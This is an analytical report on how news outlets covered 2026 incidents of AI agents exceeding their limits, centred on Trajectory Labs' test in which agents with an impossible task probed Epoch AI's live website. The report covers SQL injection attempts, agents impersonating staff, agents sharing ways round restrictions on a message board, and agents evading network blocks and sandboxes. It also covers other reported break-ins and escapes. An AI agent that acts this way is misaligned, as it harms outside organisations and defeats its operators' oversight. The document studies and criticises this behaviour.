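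The sandbox in the last round was the only properly closed environment in the experiment, and no known account describes an agent escaping it. IT Home reported that the agents tried to switch off the simulated network control, but did not say whether they succeeded. Their behaviour therefore most resembled the popular idea of a breakout in this round, which put nobody outside at risk.

In an earlier case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did escape, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a message board, found another way to communicate within two days of losing it, and eventually got out of their sandbox with the help of these boards. The two stories look alike in summary because Trajectory Labs' agents also built a message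 board, but OpenAI had meant to confine its agents, while Trajectory Labs had not tried to in the first round.

### What kind of limits the agents broke

The strongest case for calling the agents "out of control" comes from the second round, when they kept getting back to the live site despite repeated blocks. Bad luck or a single odd request can't easily explain that.

It is harder to tell whether the agents treated the blocks as prohibitions. A deliberately blocked connection can look much the same to a program as a broken server, and developers build agents to try something else when a step fails. If nobody had told the agents to stay off the live site, some of what the press called evasion could have been ordinary troubleshooting carried much too far.

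Three details count against such an innocent reading. Some agents had worked out that they were using a copy before they went looking for the original. Agents also used their message board to exchange ways of getting round restrictions, which suggests that they recognized the obstacles as restrictions. Troubleshooting also doesn't explain why an agent would pose as an Epoch AI employee. However, the impersonation happened in the first round, before the blocks existed, and "restrictions" may be Trajectory Labs' or a journalist's word for what the agents discussed. The agents' own messages would be better evidence than any account of them.

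The limits also came from different people. In the first round, agents looked for passwords against the wishes of the website's owner, Epoch AI, which had never agreed to the test. In the second round, they also got past barriers put up by their own operator. Only the operator's barriers have much to do with control in the usual sense, because Epoch AI had never been in charge of the agents. A headline that calls the whole affair "out of control" doesn't distinguish the trespass against Epoch AI from the failure of the operator's own restrictions.

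### Whether anyone could stop them

Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek. The sentence in the outlet's search title about researchers stopping the tests is evidence against the most alarming reading of the sentence before it, because researchers can only stop a test they still control. The company had earlier changed the agents' target and moved them into a sandbox, which also required control over where they ran. No known account describes an agent that kept working after someone tried to shut it down, or one that copied itself to another machine.

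The suspension is weaker evidence about the first round. It shows that the company could end its experiments once it decided to, but not that it would have noticed trouble in time. If nobody at the company was watching during the hours before it contacted Epoch AI, its ability to stop the agents did not help the institute. That would be a serious failure of supervision, but a different problem from agents resisting being switched off.

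The phrase is still defensible. People call a fire out of control when it spreads past the firebreaks, even if the fire brigade puts it out the next day. For part of the second round, Trajectory Labs apparently could not keep the agents running and also keep them away from the live site, so its restrictions had failed and the situation was out of control in that everyday sense. The comparison is imperfect because Trajectory Labs presumably could have ended the run at any point, whereas nobody can switch off a forest fire. The company chose to adjust the restrictions and continue.

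The Italian and Chinese articles do not mention that the company suspended testing, so their readers could not take this into account. IT Home left it out even though its headline was about a test losing control.

### The Gemini break-ins disclosed in September

Writers covering the November incident could reuse the language of two months earlier, when English-language outlets described Gemini's break-ins at three companies as an escape. Moon (2026) used the word "escaped" in an Engadget article, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Geller's headline conveyed the same idea, as did Antipov's Russian headline, in which Gemini left the test range.

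Italian headlines were less dramatic about the exit. Il Post's *Anche il modello di intelligenza artificiale Gemini si è infiltrato nei computer* (2026) describes Gemini infiltrating some companies' computers, and Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini ha attaccato tre aziende a maggio* describes it attacking three companies in May. Il Post's headline begins with *anche* ("also"), and Engadget's headline uses "also" as well. Both outlets were adding Gemini to a series that readers already knew, which makes it easier to reuse the wording of the previous story.

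The facts of that case fit "escape" poorly. Irregular, the company that ran the test, had explained in its August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that its engineers picked a fictional company name for the target without noticing that a little-known real domain had the same name. They gave the attacking model internal addresses for the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of cases, the models tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because the environment had internet access.

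Irregular wrote this before Google's case became public, so it was describing other companies' models. But in the Reuters text carried by The Straits Times, an Irregular spokesperson said the Gemini incident involved the same issue. If so, the way out was already open, and "broke out" is misleading. The phrase still has some basis, because the models had directions to a target inside the simulation and a few went elsewhere. One accidental match between names also doesn't obviously explain how Gemini reached three companies.

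Google's reply dealt mainly with what the model did after it got into the companies' systems. According to the same Reuters text, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system and used credentials from a public repository to get into the other two. Heather Adkins, the company's vice-president of security engineering, said it stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. Deccan Chronicle, which accused Gemini of cyberattacks in its headline, quoted her in the article's summary: "In all three of these instances, the model stopped". Google called the episode "mistaken identity", said the model had "acted appropriately", and denied that the episode was an example of misalignment. Those remarks come from Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays The Verge's article and, through it, the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

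Google had an obvious interest in the mildest interpretation, and according to Bot Mutiny it did not disclose the incident until the Journal approached it. Its point that the model stopped on its own is still relevant, but it doesn't show that the operators could have stopped the model, since nobody had to try. The model had also already got past a password by guessing, so the fact that it later stopped doesn't refute the claim that it broke a limit.

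The same defence would be hard to use for the October tests. By Google's account, Gemini mistook real sites for part of the exercise in May and stopped when it learned they were real. In October, some agents learned that the site in front of them was part of the exercise and went looking for the real one. Mistaking a real site for a test site can't explain that, although the agents may still have believed their task allowed them to use the real site.

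### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had published an incident report in August. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" and attributed it partly to its own design choices for the evaluation.

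Commentators disagreed about whether this was an escape. Hexnode, a software vendor, wrote on its blog that the case did not involve a sandbox escape, and that the risk came from giving agents access to the public internet without properly enforced boundaries. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), by Glyn Moody, lists the same case among three major incidents of agents "evading containment" in their sandboxes. Moody also quotes the institute's finding that an agent bypassed some network restrictions, so the disagreement may be about how much of a barrier an agent has to get past for it to count as an escape. The same question applies to the second round of the October tests, in which agents had internet access and got around a restriction on part of it.

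Meta had also rejected the term in August, when, according to The Straits Times, it said its own incident during an Irregular test involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyberattack. Companies and commentators were therefore arguing about the word three months before anyone could apply it to the October tests.

| Case in 2026 | Agents left a closed environment | Agents got past a limit | Operators unable to stop them |
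|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, tested by Irregular, May | Probably not, if internet access was on | Yes, password protection | No sign of it; Google says the model stopped |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Disputed | Yes, some network restrictions | No sign of it |
| Trajectory Labs, October | No | Yes, repeatedly | No, though some restrictions failed |

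### Whether the November articles confused the cases

A careless writer could easily have confused the October tests with Irregular's. Both involved Gemini, an outside testing company, real websites and a search for credentials, and the reports appeared two months apart. An article that confused them might have named Irregular, mentioned three companies, or described the agents as guessing their way in.

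The November coverage shows no sign of this. IT Home, Punto Informatico and DoNews name Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI and do not mention Irregular. GeekWeek also names both in its introduction and puts the tests in October. Tróia's summary identifies Epoch AI's site as the target. BleepingComputer's title refers to a single "real website", which fits the October tests and not the three companies in the other story.

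The earlier cases may have influenced the coverage more generally, by leading some writers to see the new incident as one more in a series. GeekWeek's Krzysztof Sulikowski opens his main text by asking whether readers had expected later software to behave itself after the scandals over OpenAI's agents, so he had those incidents in mind when he wrote that Gemini's agents had slipped out of control. Luca Colantuoni ends his Punto Informatico article by claiming that agents "often" reach real sites. That would make more sense if he were drawing on several incidents rather than one, but he cites no other examples. Neither writer misstates a fact about the October tests in these passages.

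Availability doesn't explain everything, however, since none of the November titles took up the words for escape that English headlines had offered in September.

### The objection to "rogue"

In the September Techdirt article, Moody objected to describing agents as going "rogue". He called the word one of those "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" (descriptions of a thing as if it were human) that make good clickbait but obscure important issues. His headline also reported that increasingly concerned researchers were calling for AI development to slow, so he was not trying to play the incidents down.

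The October tests give his objection some support. Calling a soldier or a trader rogue blames that person's character and suggests that they have turned against the people they worked for. But Trajectory Labs' agents kept pursuing the goal the company had given them. Axios described the general pattern more exactly in August, writing that across dozens of AI breaches humans had defined the objective while the agents improvised the means. "Rogue" describes only the agents' part, and a reader who sees only that word has no reason to ask who set the task or who left the internet connected.

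Moody's own wording shows how hard the problem is to avoid. He writes of agents "evading containment" and taking over a wiki, and both expressions suggest purpose nearly as strongly as "rogue" does. "Evading containment" also implies that containment existed, so although it is more technical than "rogue", it would have been less accurate for the first round of the October tests.

The best reply to Moody is that repeated action against known limits needs a name, and that "bug" and "malfunction" are inaccurate because a program that merely malfunctions doesn't look for another route each time someone closes one. Researchers have also used "rogue" for this sort of behaviour. Two weeks after Moody's article, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the word in the title of a report from the research organisation Transluce, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*.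 They found that agents had used a web security service to get round restrictions on their internet access and had made three attempts to hack providers of public data.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, applied "rogue" to agents that probed government sites aggressively and sometimes violated explicit usage policies. They reported that two rudimentary hacking attempts had failed and that they had found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. The researchers used the word a day before Euronews published its "rogue AI agents" headline, though editors may well like it because it attracts clicks.

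A weakness of the reply is that it depends on knowing what the limits were. Cable and colleagues worked from records in web archives and a scanning service, which can show what an agent requested but not necessarily what its operator had told it to do. An agent that looks rogue from outside could therefore be following instructions. The evidence is better for the October tests, because the operator published an account and had set up the blocks itself, although its instructions about the live site are unclear.

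Writers who need a label don't have to use "rogue". The UK AI Security Institute described the behaviour as "unsanctioned", which means that nobody gave permission and implies nothing about the agents' character. But the word could describe a single stray request or an agent that gets round one block after another. Writers can make the difference clear by adding what happened, as BleepingComputer did with "repeatedly bypassed safeguards to attack real website", though that phrase leaves open which safeguards were bypassed.

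None of the November headlines uses "rogue" or a direct equivalent, but Moody's complaint also applies to GeekWeek's headline about an agent that will do everything to reach its goal. Sulikowski opens with a question about OpenAI's successors, asking whether readers thought the new software would be *grzeczne*, the word Polish parents use for well-behaved children.

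## What the articles said about the test's design

How badly the agents behaved depends partly on what Trajectory Labs had asked of them. The most important facts about the design are that the task was impossible, that the company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, that the safeguards in Google's API were on, and that the researchers wanted to see whether the agents would break limits to finish the job. An article that left out any of these facts could mislead readers even if it reported every event correctly.

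| Article | Impossible task | "Never give up" instruction | Safeguards on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Home | First paragraph | Second paragraph | Second paragraph | Third paragraph |
| Geekweek Interia | Introduction | Third paragraph of the main text | Second paragraph of the main text | Second paragraph of the main text, in general terms |
| Punto Informatico | Second paragraph | Left out | Implied | Second paragraph |
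| DoNews | Left out | First sentence | Left out | Left out |

### The instruction and the task

The articles quote the instruction only in translation, so its exact English wording is uncertain. The Polish version in Geekweek Interia, "NEVER give up and NEVER stop", is probably the closest. Krzysztof Sulikowski wrote that the experiment consisted of repeatedly giving the agents this instruction. In its article on 凤凰网, IT Home treated the instruction and the safeguards as the two conditions of the test and did not mention repetition.

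"Repeatedly" could mean that the prompt contained the order to continue several times, or that the company sent it again whenever an agent tried to finish. An agent's run normally ends when the model gives a final answer. If Trajectory Labs answered each final answer with another order, it would in effect have rejected even a correct report that the agent had found nothing. If the order appeared only in the original prompt, the agent could probably have reported the problem and ended its run.

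Even in the milder case, "Never stop" was a bad order to combine with an impossible task. The order does little harm when a task is solvable, because the agent finds the answer and has nothing left to do. With an impossible task, an agent that took the order literally would have had to keep looking even after reporting that the problems did not exist.

The agents' task from the start was to search for the official answers, but Punto Informatico wrote that the researchers asked them to provide answers. A reader of the Italian article could think the agents were given a maths exam, gave up on the maths and decided to cheat.

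### Which facts each article gave

IT Home mentioned the impossible task in its opening sentence. In its preview text for search results and social media, it also said that researchers had deliberately asked for answers to non-existent problems to test whether the model would break safety limits. The headline was about a test losing control, but readers who saw only that and the preview could still learn that the researchers had made the task impossible on purpose.

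IT Home reports the company's defence much later in the same article, after the account of the last round. Trajectory Labs stressed that it had never told the agents to hack a website or impersonate staff. A reader who stopped halfway would know about the pressure on the agents, but not that the company denied ordering the attacks.

Geekweek Interia gives the same basic facts much less prominence. Neither its preview text nor the three-point summary near the top of the page mentions the task, the instruction or the safeguards. The instruction appears only in the third paragraph of the main text, under the subheading about AI doing everything to reach its goal. By then many readers will have formed their own idea of why the agents kept going. Sulikowski did put the instruction and the safeguards in bold, so anyone who skimmed that far would probably notice them.

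In his introduction, he writes that the task "prompted" the AI to attack the site and pose as employees, which is a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. He also calls the task "seemingly" impossible, which implies that the agents might have found a way to do it. The main text drops "seemingly" and makes clear that the problems did not exist.

Punto Informatico has the most serious omission in the longer articles. Luca Colantuoni explains the impossible task well and follows the agents from one block to the next, but doesn't mention that anyone had ordered them to continue. It therefore looks as if the model itself was determined to get in. Knowing that the task was impossible doesn't correct this impression and, if anything, makes the agents look more obsessive, because they kept looking for something they could not find.

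The subheading "AI agents ignore the instructions" makes the problem worse. The articles report only two instructions, to get the answers and to keep going, and the agents followed both. Colantuoni may have meant "restrictions", the word he uses in the text below it. He may also not have known about the instruction, if BleepingComputer did not report it.

DoNews instead left out the task. Its brief begins by saying that the agents kept probing Epoch AI's real website after receiving a "never stop" instruction, and that they were trying to steal passwords and logs. With no mention of the maths problems, readers could easily think that Trajectory Labs had told the agents never to stop hacking. They could also think the passwords were the goal, when the agents apparently wanted them as a way to reach the answers. Leaving out the task can therefore mislead readers as much as leaving out the instruction,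 although it makes the testers look worse.

The one-sentence summary of Tróia's article gives none of the four facts, which is unsurprising at that length.

### What it meant that the safeguards were on

People who had followed the earlier incidents of 2026 had reason to assume that the safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that three of those incidents involved Claude models that were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes". The same was true of the model in the UK AI Security Institute's case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, where safeguards could keep testers from seeing everything a model can do.

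Unlike the tests behind the summer's incidents, the October tests were not hacking exercises with an unprotected model. IT Home relays Trajectory Labs' advice that researchers should use closed sandboxes even when a test has nothing to do with cybersecurity, which suggests that the company considered its own test unrelated to cybersecurity. A DoNews reader who knew about the summer's incidents would probably have assumed that the October tests were of the same kind.

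That assumption would make the result seem less worrying than it was. In August the UK AI Security Institute could reassure readers that the models were not commercially available in the configuration it used. Trajectory Labs could not easily say the same, because it apparently used the public release with Google's protections in place. An article that doesn't mention the safeguards therefore makes the model look better, while one that doesn't mention the instruction makes it look worse. Omitting both does not necessarily make an article balanced, since readers may notice only one of the effects.

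"Safeguards on" is vague. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on training, on safeguards that operate while the model is running, and on monitoring and account enforcement after launch. Sulikowski's phrase, "built-in API safeguards", fits those that operate while the model is running but could also include others. Neither IT Home nor Punto Informatico specifies which safeguards Trajectory Labs meant.

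The distinction matters because many safeguards try to stop people from misusing a model by recognising harmful requests. A request for the answers to some maths problems does not look harmful, so such a safeguard may have had nothing to detect at first, though the later attempts at SQL injection should have given it more evidence. If so, the tests exposed a gap in what the safeguards covered, rather than a failure to do what Google had designed them for.

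Colantuoni implies that Google's protections were on, but does not say so directly. He writes that the agents got round restrictions meant to prevent misalignment, and concludes that protections against misalignment "are not effective". He seems to lump Google's safeguards together with the network blocks that Trajectory Labs added during the tests.

The safeguards did not prevent every unauthorised attempt, but calling them ineffective goes too far, because they may have prevented some. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have needed to give the same task to agents with the safeguards off, and neither IT Home nor Punto Informatico mentions such runs. According to IT Home, Trajectory Labs admitted only that it had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards and had not added protections of its own, which would be a mistake even if those safeguards usually worked.

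### Whether the instruction provoked the attacks

There is a good case that the design provoked the behaviour. Trajectory Labs gave the agents a goal they could not reach, told them not to stop, and pointed them towards material that a benchmark's owner would normally guard. A person given similar orders by an employer might also cut corners. On this view, the tests show what Gemini 4 Argon does under unusual pressure.

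Scientific American quoted a blunter version of this argument in an article about earlier incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told the magazine, concerned that the human decisions behind such incidents would be overlooked. That fairly describes tests in which the researchers asked for hacking. It fits the October tests less well, because Trajectory Labs asked for answers and the agents chose the attacks themselves.

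An order to persist also doesn't permit every method, just as an editor who tells a reporter never to give up on a story isn't permitting burglary. The agents had honest ways to continue, such as searching more public pages or checking whether they had misread the request. Once Epoch AI had opened its hotline, they could also have asked the staff truthfully whether the problems existed. The order may explain why an agent kept sending messages, but not why some of those messages claimed to come from an employee.

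Trajectory Labs' denial partly supports this argument. If the company never told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone, they were not simply following an order to attack. But the denial concerns what the researchers wrote in their instructions, and an instruction can make misconduct more likely without mentioning it. IT Home does not report any claim by Trajectory Labs that the agents would have behaved the same way without being told to continue.

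The two arguments are compatible, because one is about why the agents acted as they did and the other is about what they had permission to do. Anthropic similarly blamed the summer's incidents on both a failure of operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which it counted as an alignment problem. In the Scientific American article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also saw a problem in the routes that agents repeatedly chose, separate from the human decisions that Mitchell emphasised.

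The pressure in the October tests was similar enough to ordinary use for the result to be relevant. People tell agents to keep working until a job is done, and they sometimes ask for things that don't exist, such as a deleted file or a misremembered report. They rarely do both at once while insisting in capital letters that the agent must never stop. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards did not rule out this behaviour, but they give little indication of how often a normal customer would see it.

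The best way to measure the effect of the instruction to continue would be to give similar agents the same task without it. If those agents reported finding nothing and stopped, the instruction would be the likely cause of the attacks. If they attacked the site about as often, the instruction would be a much weaker excuse. The researchers would also have to keep the groups from sharing a message board.

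IT Home and Punto Informatico do not mention any such comparison. Trajectory Labs may have made one and described it in its report, since a news article could easily leave out a control group. The closest thing in IT Home's account is the sandbox round, which the company ran to see whether the agents would behave differently offline. But the agents were probably still under orders never to stop, in which case that round doesn't separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of the instruction.

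Anthropic's records give a rough idea of how rare serious cases are, though for different models. After identifying four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe or worse. Most of those transcripts presumably came from agents that lacked open internet access or an order to continue indefinitely, so they don't show how often agents with both would get into outside systems. But they give little support to Colantuoni's claim that agents "often" get round protections and reach real sites.

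## How the numbers and the order of events changed

The figures about the October tests changed little as the story spread, but articles used them to count different things. Articles differed on whether 40 or 80 agents had targeted Epoch AI's website, and on whether some or all of 487 messages came from agents in disguise.

| Figure | Epoch AI's summary | IT Home | Punto Informatico | DoNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
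| Agents | None | About 40 that began probing the live site | 80 that the researchers used | None |
| Invented problems | None | "Some" | Ten | None |
| Requests | None | 36,411, to an interface | None | 36,000, destination left out |
| Messages | None | 487, some under false identities | None | 487, all disguised |
| Period for those counts | None | Three hours after the hotline opened | None | Three hours, start left out |
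| Separate events | Three | No total | No total | One test |
| Date of the tests | October | None | Late October | November |

Neither the introduction and summary of GeekWeek's article nor the one-sentence summary of Tróia's contains any of the counts.

Only the three events and the October date come directly from one of the two organisations. In its article on 凤凰网, IT Home credits the figure of about 40 agents to Trajectory Labs' report but doesn't say who counted the requests and messages. Punto Informatico gives no source for its 80 agents and ten problems except a general credit to BleepingComputer. If an English article got one of these numbers wrong, the Italian or Chinese version would probably have repeated the mistake.

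### Forty agents or eighty

The two numbers probably count different things. IT Home wrote that about 40 agents "began probing" the live site, while Punto Informatico wrote of "the 80 agents used by the researchers", which seems to mean all the agents Trajectory Labs launched. If so, about half of them probed the site.

Trajectory Labs may instead have run about 40 agents in the first round and more in later ones, for a total of 80. In that case, every agent in the first round may have probed the site. The difference matters for judging how readily the model misbehaves, because the number of agents that misbehaved is hard to interpret without the number that had the chance to. Neither article gives both numbers, so readers of either one can't tell whether half the agents or all of them probed the site.

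In Punto Informatico, Luca Colantuoni introduces the 80 agents and then writes that "instead" they began looking for administrators' credentials, attempting SQL injection and impersonating employees. This wording attributes the behavior to all 80. If only 40 probed the site, the figure of 80 is accurate but misleading, because the article blames twice as many agents as took part.

IT Home's headline has 40 agents attacking the site and sharing vulnerabilities with each other, but its article uses "about 40" only for the agents that began probing. The article does not give the number that used the shared message board, and it describes only "some" agents as realising that they were on a copy of the site. The figure of 40 therefore applies only to the first round.

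Either number can also exaggerate the scale of the incident. Eighty agents built on one model are closer to 80 runs of the same program than to 80 different hackers. Trajectory Labs chose how many agents to start, and could have produced more offenders by running more agents.

No other article gives a different figure for the ten invented problems, and IT Home refers only to "some" non-existent problems. It is unclear whether each agent had to find all ten answers or the company divided the problems among the agents. An equal division would work with either 40 or 80 agents, at four or eight per problem, so the number of problems doesn't help to explain the number of agents.

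### What 36,411 requests measure

A program sends a server a request for each thing it tries to fetch, such as a page, an image or the result of a search. Opening one ordinary web page can produce dozens of requests. An agent with a command line can also write a short script that sends thousands, so a large total may reflect only a few decisions by the model. Failed connections also add to the total if the program keeps retrying.

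Readers can therefore learn little from the total about how serious the behaviour was. A single successful SQL injection can expose a whole database, so it can do more harm than thousands of visits to public pages. To judge the danger, readers would need to know how many requests contained an attempted attack or a guessed password, and how many agents sent them. IT Home mentions SQL injection attempts right after the totals but doesn't give a number for them.

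It is also unclear where the requests went. IT Home reported that the agents sent them to an interface "researchers" had set up in advance, but it used that word for people at both organisations. The passage is about the agent hotline, so the interface was probably part of it. If so, there were about 75 requests for every message, and most of the traffic may have come from programs checking for a reply. Using the hotline was not in itself an attack on the live site.

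"In advance" doesn't fit the hotline well, however, because Epoch AI set it up only after noticing the agents. IT Home may have meant only that the interface existed before the requests arrived. Or Trajectory Labs may have prepared the interface for the experiment, in which case the total could include traffic that never reached Epoch AI. Either way, 36,411 is not a count of attacks.

The rate is less dramatic than the total. The 36,411 requests over three hours average about 200 a minute. With 40 agents, each would have made an average of one request every 12 seconds, and with 80, one every 24 seconds. By comparison, attacks designed to overload a website can involve millions of requests a second.

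The counts cover only the three hours after the hotline opened, one busy period in an experiment with several rounds. They leave out the earlier probing that first caught Epoch AI's attention and everything from the next morning onwards.

DoNews rounded the total to 36,000, which is harmless, but left out the interface. Its previous sentence is about agents probing Epoch AI's real website, so a reader would naturally assume that all 36,000 requests went there. The brief also uses the word 含 ("including") to count the SQL injection attempts among the 36,000 requests and 487 messages. IT Home had introduced them as a further finding, with 此外 ("in addition").

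DoNews also places the agents' attempts to get past CAPTCHA puzzles in the same three hours. In IT Home's article, these attempts come much later, after the description of the message board. By combining them with the first round's traffic, DoNews made those three hours look more hostile than its probable source did.

### How all 487 messages became disguised

IT Home reports a total of 487 messages. It says some of these messages (其中一些消息) tried to pass as coming from real Epoch AI employees, while the senders of some others (另一些) falsely claimed to be engineers to ask for information about the benchmark. DoNews writes only 487条伪装消息 ("487 disguised messages"), which describes all of them as disguised.

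The DoNews brief took the total from one sentence and the deception from the next, but left out the word that limited the deception to some of the messages. It put "disguised" between the number and the noun, so it described all 487 messages as disguised. With three more characters and a comma, DoNews could have written 487条消息，部分为伪装 ("487 messages, some disguised").

IT Home describes two groups of messages, both deceptive, and mentions no others. The Chinese for "some others" allows for a third group, but anyone condensing the passage quickly could easily mistake the two groups for all the messages.

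The DoNews brief is almost certainly based on IT Home's text, although the brief has a slightly earlier timestamp. Both say, in nearly the same Chinese words and the same order, that agents probed the real website of the nonprofit Epoch AI in search of administrators' passwords, logs "and other sensitive information". DoNews made two smaller changes to that sentence that also make the agents look worse. IT Home wrote that the agents "began" (开始) probing and tried to "obtain" (获取) the information, while DoNews wrote that they "continuously" (持续) probed and tried to "steal" (窃取) it.

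Human editors also drop words like "some" when they shorten a story, so the error doesn't prove that a machine made it. DoNews does label the brief as machine-generated and for reference only, but readers can't tell from the label which details to doubt, and an exact figure such as 487 looks like one of the most reliable.

The true share of deceptive messages is unknown. Epoch AI writes in its summary that agents "impersonated staff" but gives no count, and no article reports a share from either organisation. DoNews may therefore have been nearly right by accident, but it had no basis in IT Home's article for writing "all".

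IT Home reports that the hotline helped staff understand what the agents were trying to do. This is slight evidence against "all", because understanding the agents would have been easier if some had described their aims honestly, although a false message can also reveal what its sender wants.

Even an exact share of the messages would not show how many agents lied. The average was about 12 messages per agent if 40 took part and six if 80 did, but a few agents may have sent most of them.

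The other articles could not make this mistake because they gave no total, but they did simplify the false identities. Punto Informatico and GeekWeek mention agents posing as employees but leave out the supposed engineers. Tróia's summary describes agents "falsificando identidades" ("falsifying identities"), which is less specific but covers both groups.

### Three events told as one

Epoch AI counted three events, and at least one night separated the first from the rest. During that break Trajectory Labs notified the institute, and the two agreed to continue on a local copy. An article that omits the break makes the later contact with the live site look like part of the original attempt, even though it happened after both organisations knew about the problem and had tried to prevent a repeat.

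DoNews merges the events most completely. Its brief goes straight from the three hours of requests and messages to how the agents later got around restrictions, leaving out the notification, the agreement and the local copy. Trajectory Labs added its blocks only in the second round, but DoNews calls the restrictions the agents evaded 隔离措施 ("isolation measures"), so a reader could easily think the agents had been isolated from the start.

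The brief also dates the whole test to November instead of October. The mistake may come from the opening of IT Home's article, which dates the story 17 November and calls the experiment the "latest" without saying when it took place. If software summarised that paragraph, 17 November was the only date it had to use.

Tróia's summary describes both rounds in one sentence, saying that agents tried to break into the site "falsificando identidades e contornando bloqueios de rede" ("falsifying identities and getting round network blocks"). Portuguese speakers often use this construction to explain how someone did something, so the two actions look like parts of a single break-in attempt. The false identities belong to the first round and the network blocks to the second. The plural "tests" at the end of the sentence is the only hint that there was more than one stage.

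GeekWeek compressed the events similarly in its introduction, but kept more signs that they were separate. Krzysztof Sulikowski lists SQL injection, impersonation, escape from the test environment and evasion of "successive" network blocks in one sentence, as consequences of one impossible task. He also writes that the agents tried "repeatedly" to break in and that the company suspended its experiments after "a series of incidents". A reader would know that there was more than one incident, but not that the testers had changed the setup between them.

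Longer articles had space to describe the stages. IT Home and Punto Informatico both make clear that there was a break between the rounds, which matters more than giving Epoch AI's total of three.

### Who discovered what, and when

IT Home makes clear that Epoch AI detected the agents before Trajectory Labs told it about them. DoNews writes that Trajectory Labs "discovered", while testing the agents, that they kept probing the site. This is a fair description of an experimental finding, but it presents Epoch AI only as the target and omits that the institute noticed the intrusion by itself.

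GeekWeek's introduction and summary have a similar bias. They say that Trajectory Labs' researchers found the agents' message board and that the company decided to suspend its tests, but they mention no other discovery or response. Both statements fit the other accounts, but together they suggest that the testers uncovered the affair and dealt with it alone.

Punto Informatico reported Epoch AI's detection but left its timing unclear. Colantuoni lists the impersonation of employees among the agents' first actions, then adds that Epoch AI had "nel frattempo" ("in the meantime") detected the attempts. Because the article omits the hotline, the agents seem to have posed as staff while nobody was watching, perhaps to get into the site unnoticed. In IT Home's account, the agents used the false identities in messages to a hotline that Epoch AI had opened because it already knew they were there.

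## What the articles said about harm and responsibility

Epoch AI wrote in the summary of its incident report that "no private data was accessed." Punto Informatico, DoNews and IT Home (in its article on 凤凰网) left this out. They reported that agents had looked for administrators' passwords on a real website, but not whether the agents had found any.

### What the agents obtained

On the live site, the agents tried to get at private material and, by Epoch AI's account, failed. They also read public pages there after Trajectory Labs had tried to keep them away. The only known case of agents obtaining credentials was on a deliberately weakened version of the site, and it exposed nothing real.

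| Article | Wording for the attempts on the live site | Outcome for private data | Credentials from the weakened site |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Home | "Tried to obtain" sensitive information | Left out | Mentioned |
| Punto Informatico | "Tried several times" to get access | Left out | Left out |
| DoNews | "Tried to steal" sensitive information | Left out | Left out |
| Geekweek Interia, introduction and summary | Tried to break into "servers" | Not given | Not given |
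| Tróia, one-sentence summary | "Tried to invade" the site | Not given | Not given |

All five articles describe attempts, and none claims that the agents stole anything. Three of them don't report whether the attempts succeeded, so their readers can't rule out that one did.

Epoch AI's assurance covers only private data. The summary doesn't define that term, which presumably includes user accounts and any benchmark answers the institute keeps secret. The UK AI Security Institute had gone further about its own incident, saying it knew of no real-world harm at all. Epoch AI's staff spent at least part of a working day dealing with agents they had not invited, some of which lied to them. None of the articles describes this as harm, although IT Home relays Trajectory Labs' remark that such tests can affect real people.

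IT Home gives the most detail about what the agents managed to do, but some of its wording is ambiguous. It writes that after the first block the agents 重新获得页面访问权限 ("regained permission to access the pages"). Chinese software uses 权限 for the rights attached to a user's account, so the phrase can suggest that the agents had logged in somewhere. The article also says that one agent later fetched "the target website's content", but omits the word "public". Luca Colantuoni included that word in Punto Informatico, which matters a lot because anyone may read a public page.

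Both articles say the agents got back to Epoch AI's "infrastructure". The word sounds like it means an organisation's internal computer systems, but in the literal sense, anyone who opens a web page reaches the infrastructure behind it.

In IT Home's article, the passage about credentials is the most likely to mislead readers. It follows several paragraphs about renewed contact with the live site, names Epoch AI's website, and describes an agent that obtained credentials and opened pages. Only the words for "deliberately" and "vulnerable version" indicate that this was a practice target. A reader who skimmed past them would conclude that the agents had broken into Epoch AI, and nothing later in the article would correct the mistake. Colantuoni and DoNews left the episode out, so their readers can't make this error, but those readers also miss the clearest evidence that an agent could turn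 another agent's advice into a working attack.

In Geekweek Interia, Krzysztof Sulikowski writes in his introduction and three-point summary that agents tried to break into Epoch AI's "servers" (*serwery*), but in the main text he writes that they tried to break into its website. Neither word is wrong, since a website runs on servers, but "servers" could also mean the machines that hold an organisation's email and internal files.

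His summary adds that the agents used their message board to share ways of breaking "the research organisation's" security. That wording suggests the agents had learned how to defeat Epoch AI's real defences, which no known account supports. The only example in IT Home's article concerns the weakened site, and the other methods on the board may have been ways around Trajectory Labs' own blocks.

### Who said that the model was Gemini

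Sulikowski is the only writer known to have reported Epoch AI's caveat that it had not independently verified which models took part. The caveat appears in the third paragraph of his main text, after a headline, introduction and summary that all present Gemini's involvement as fact.

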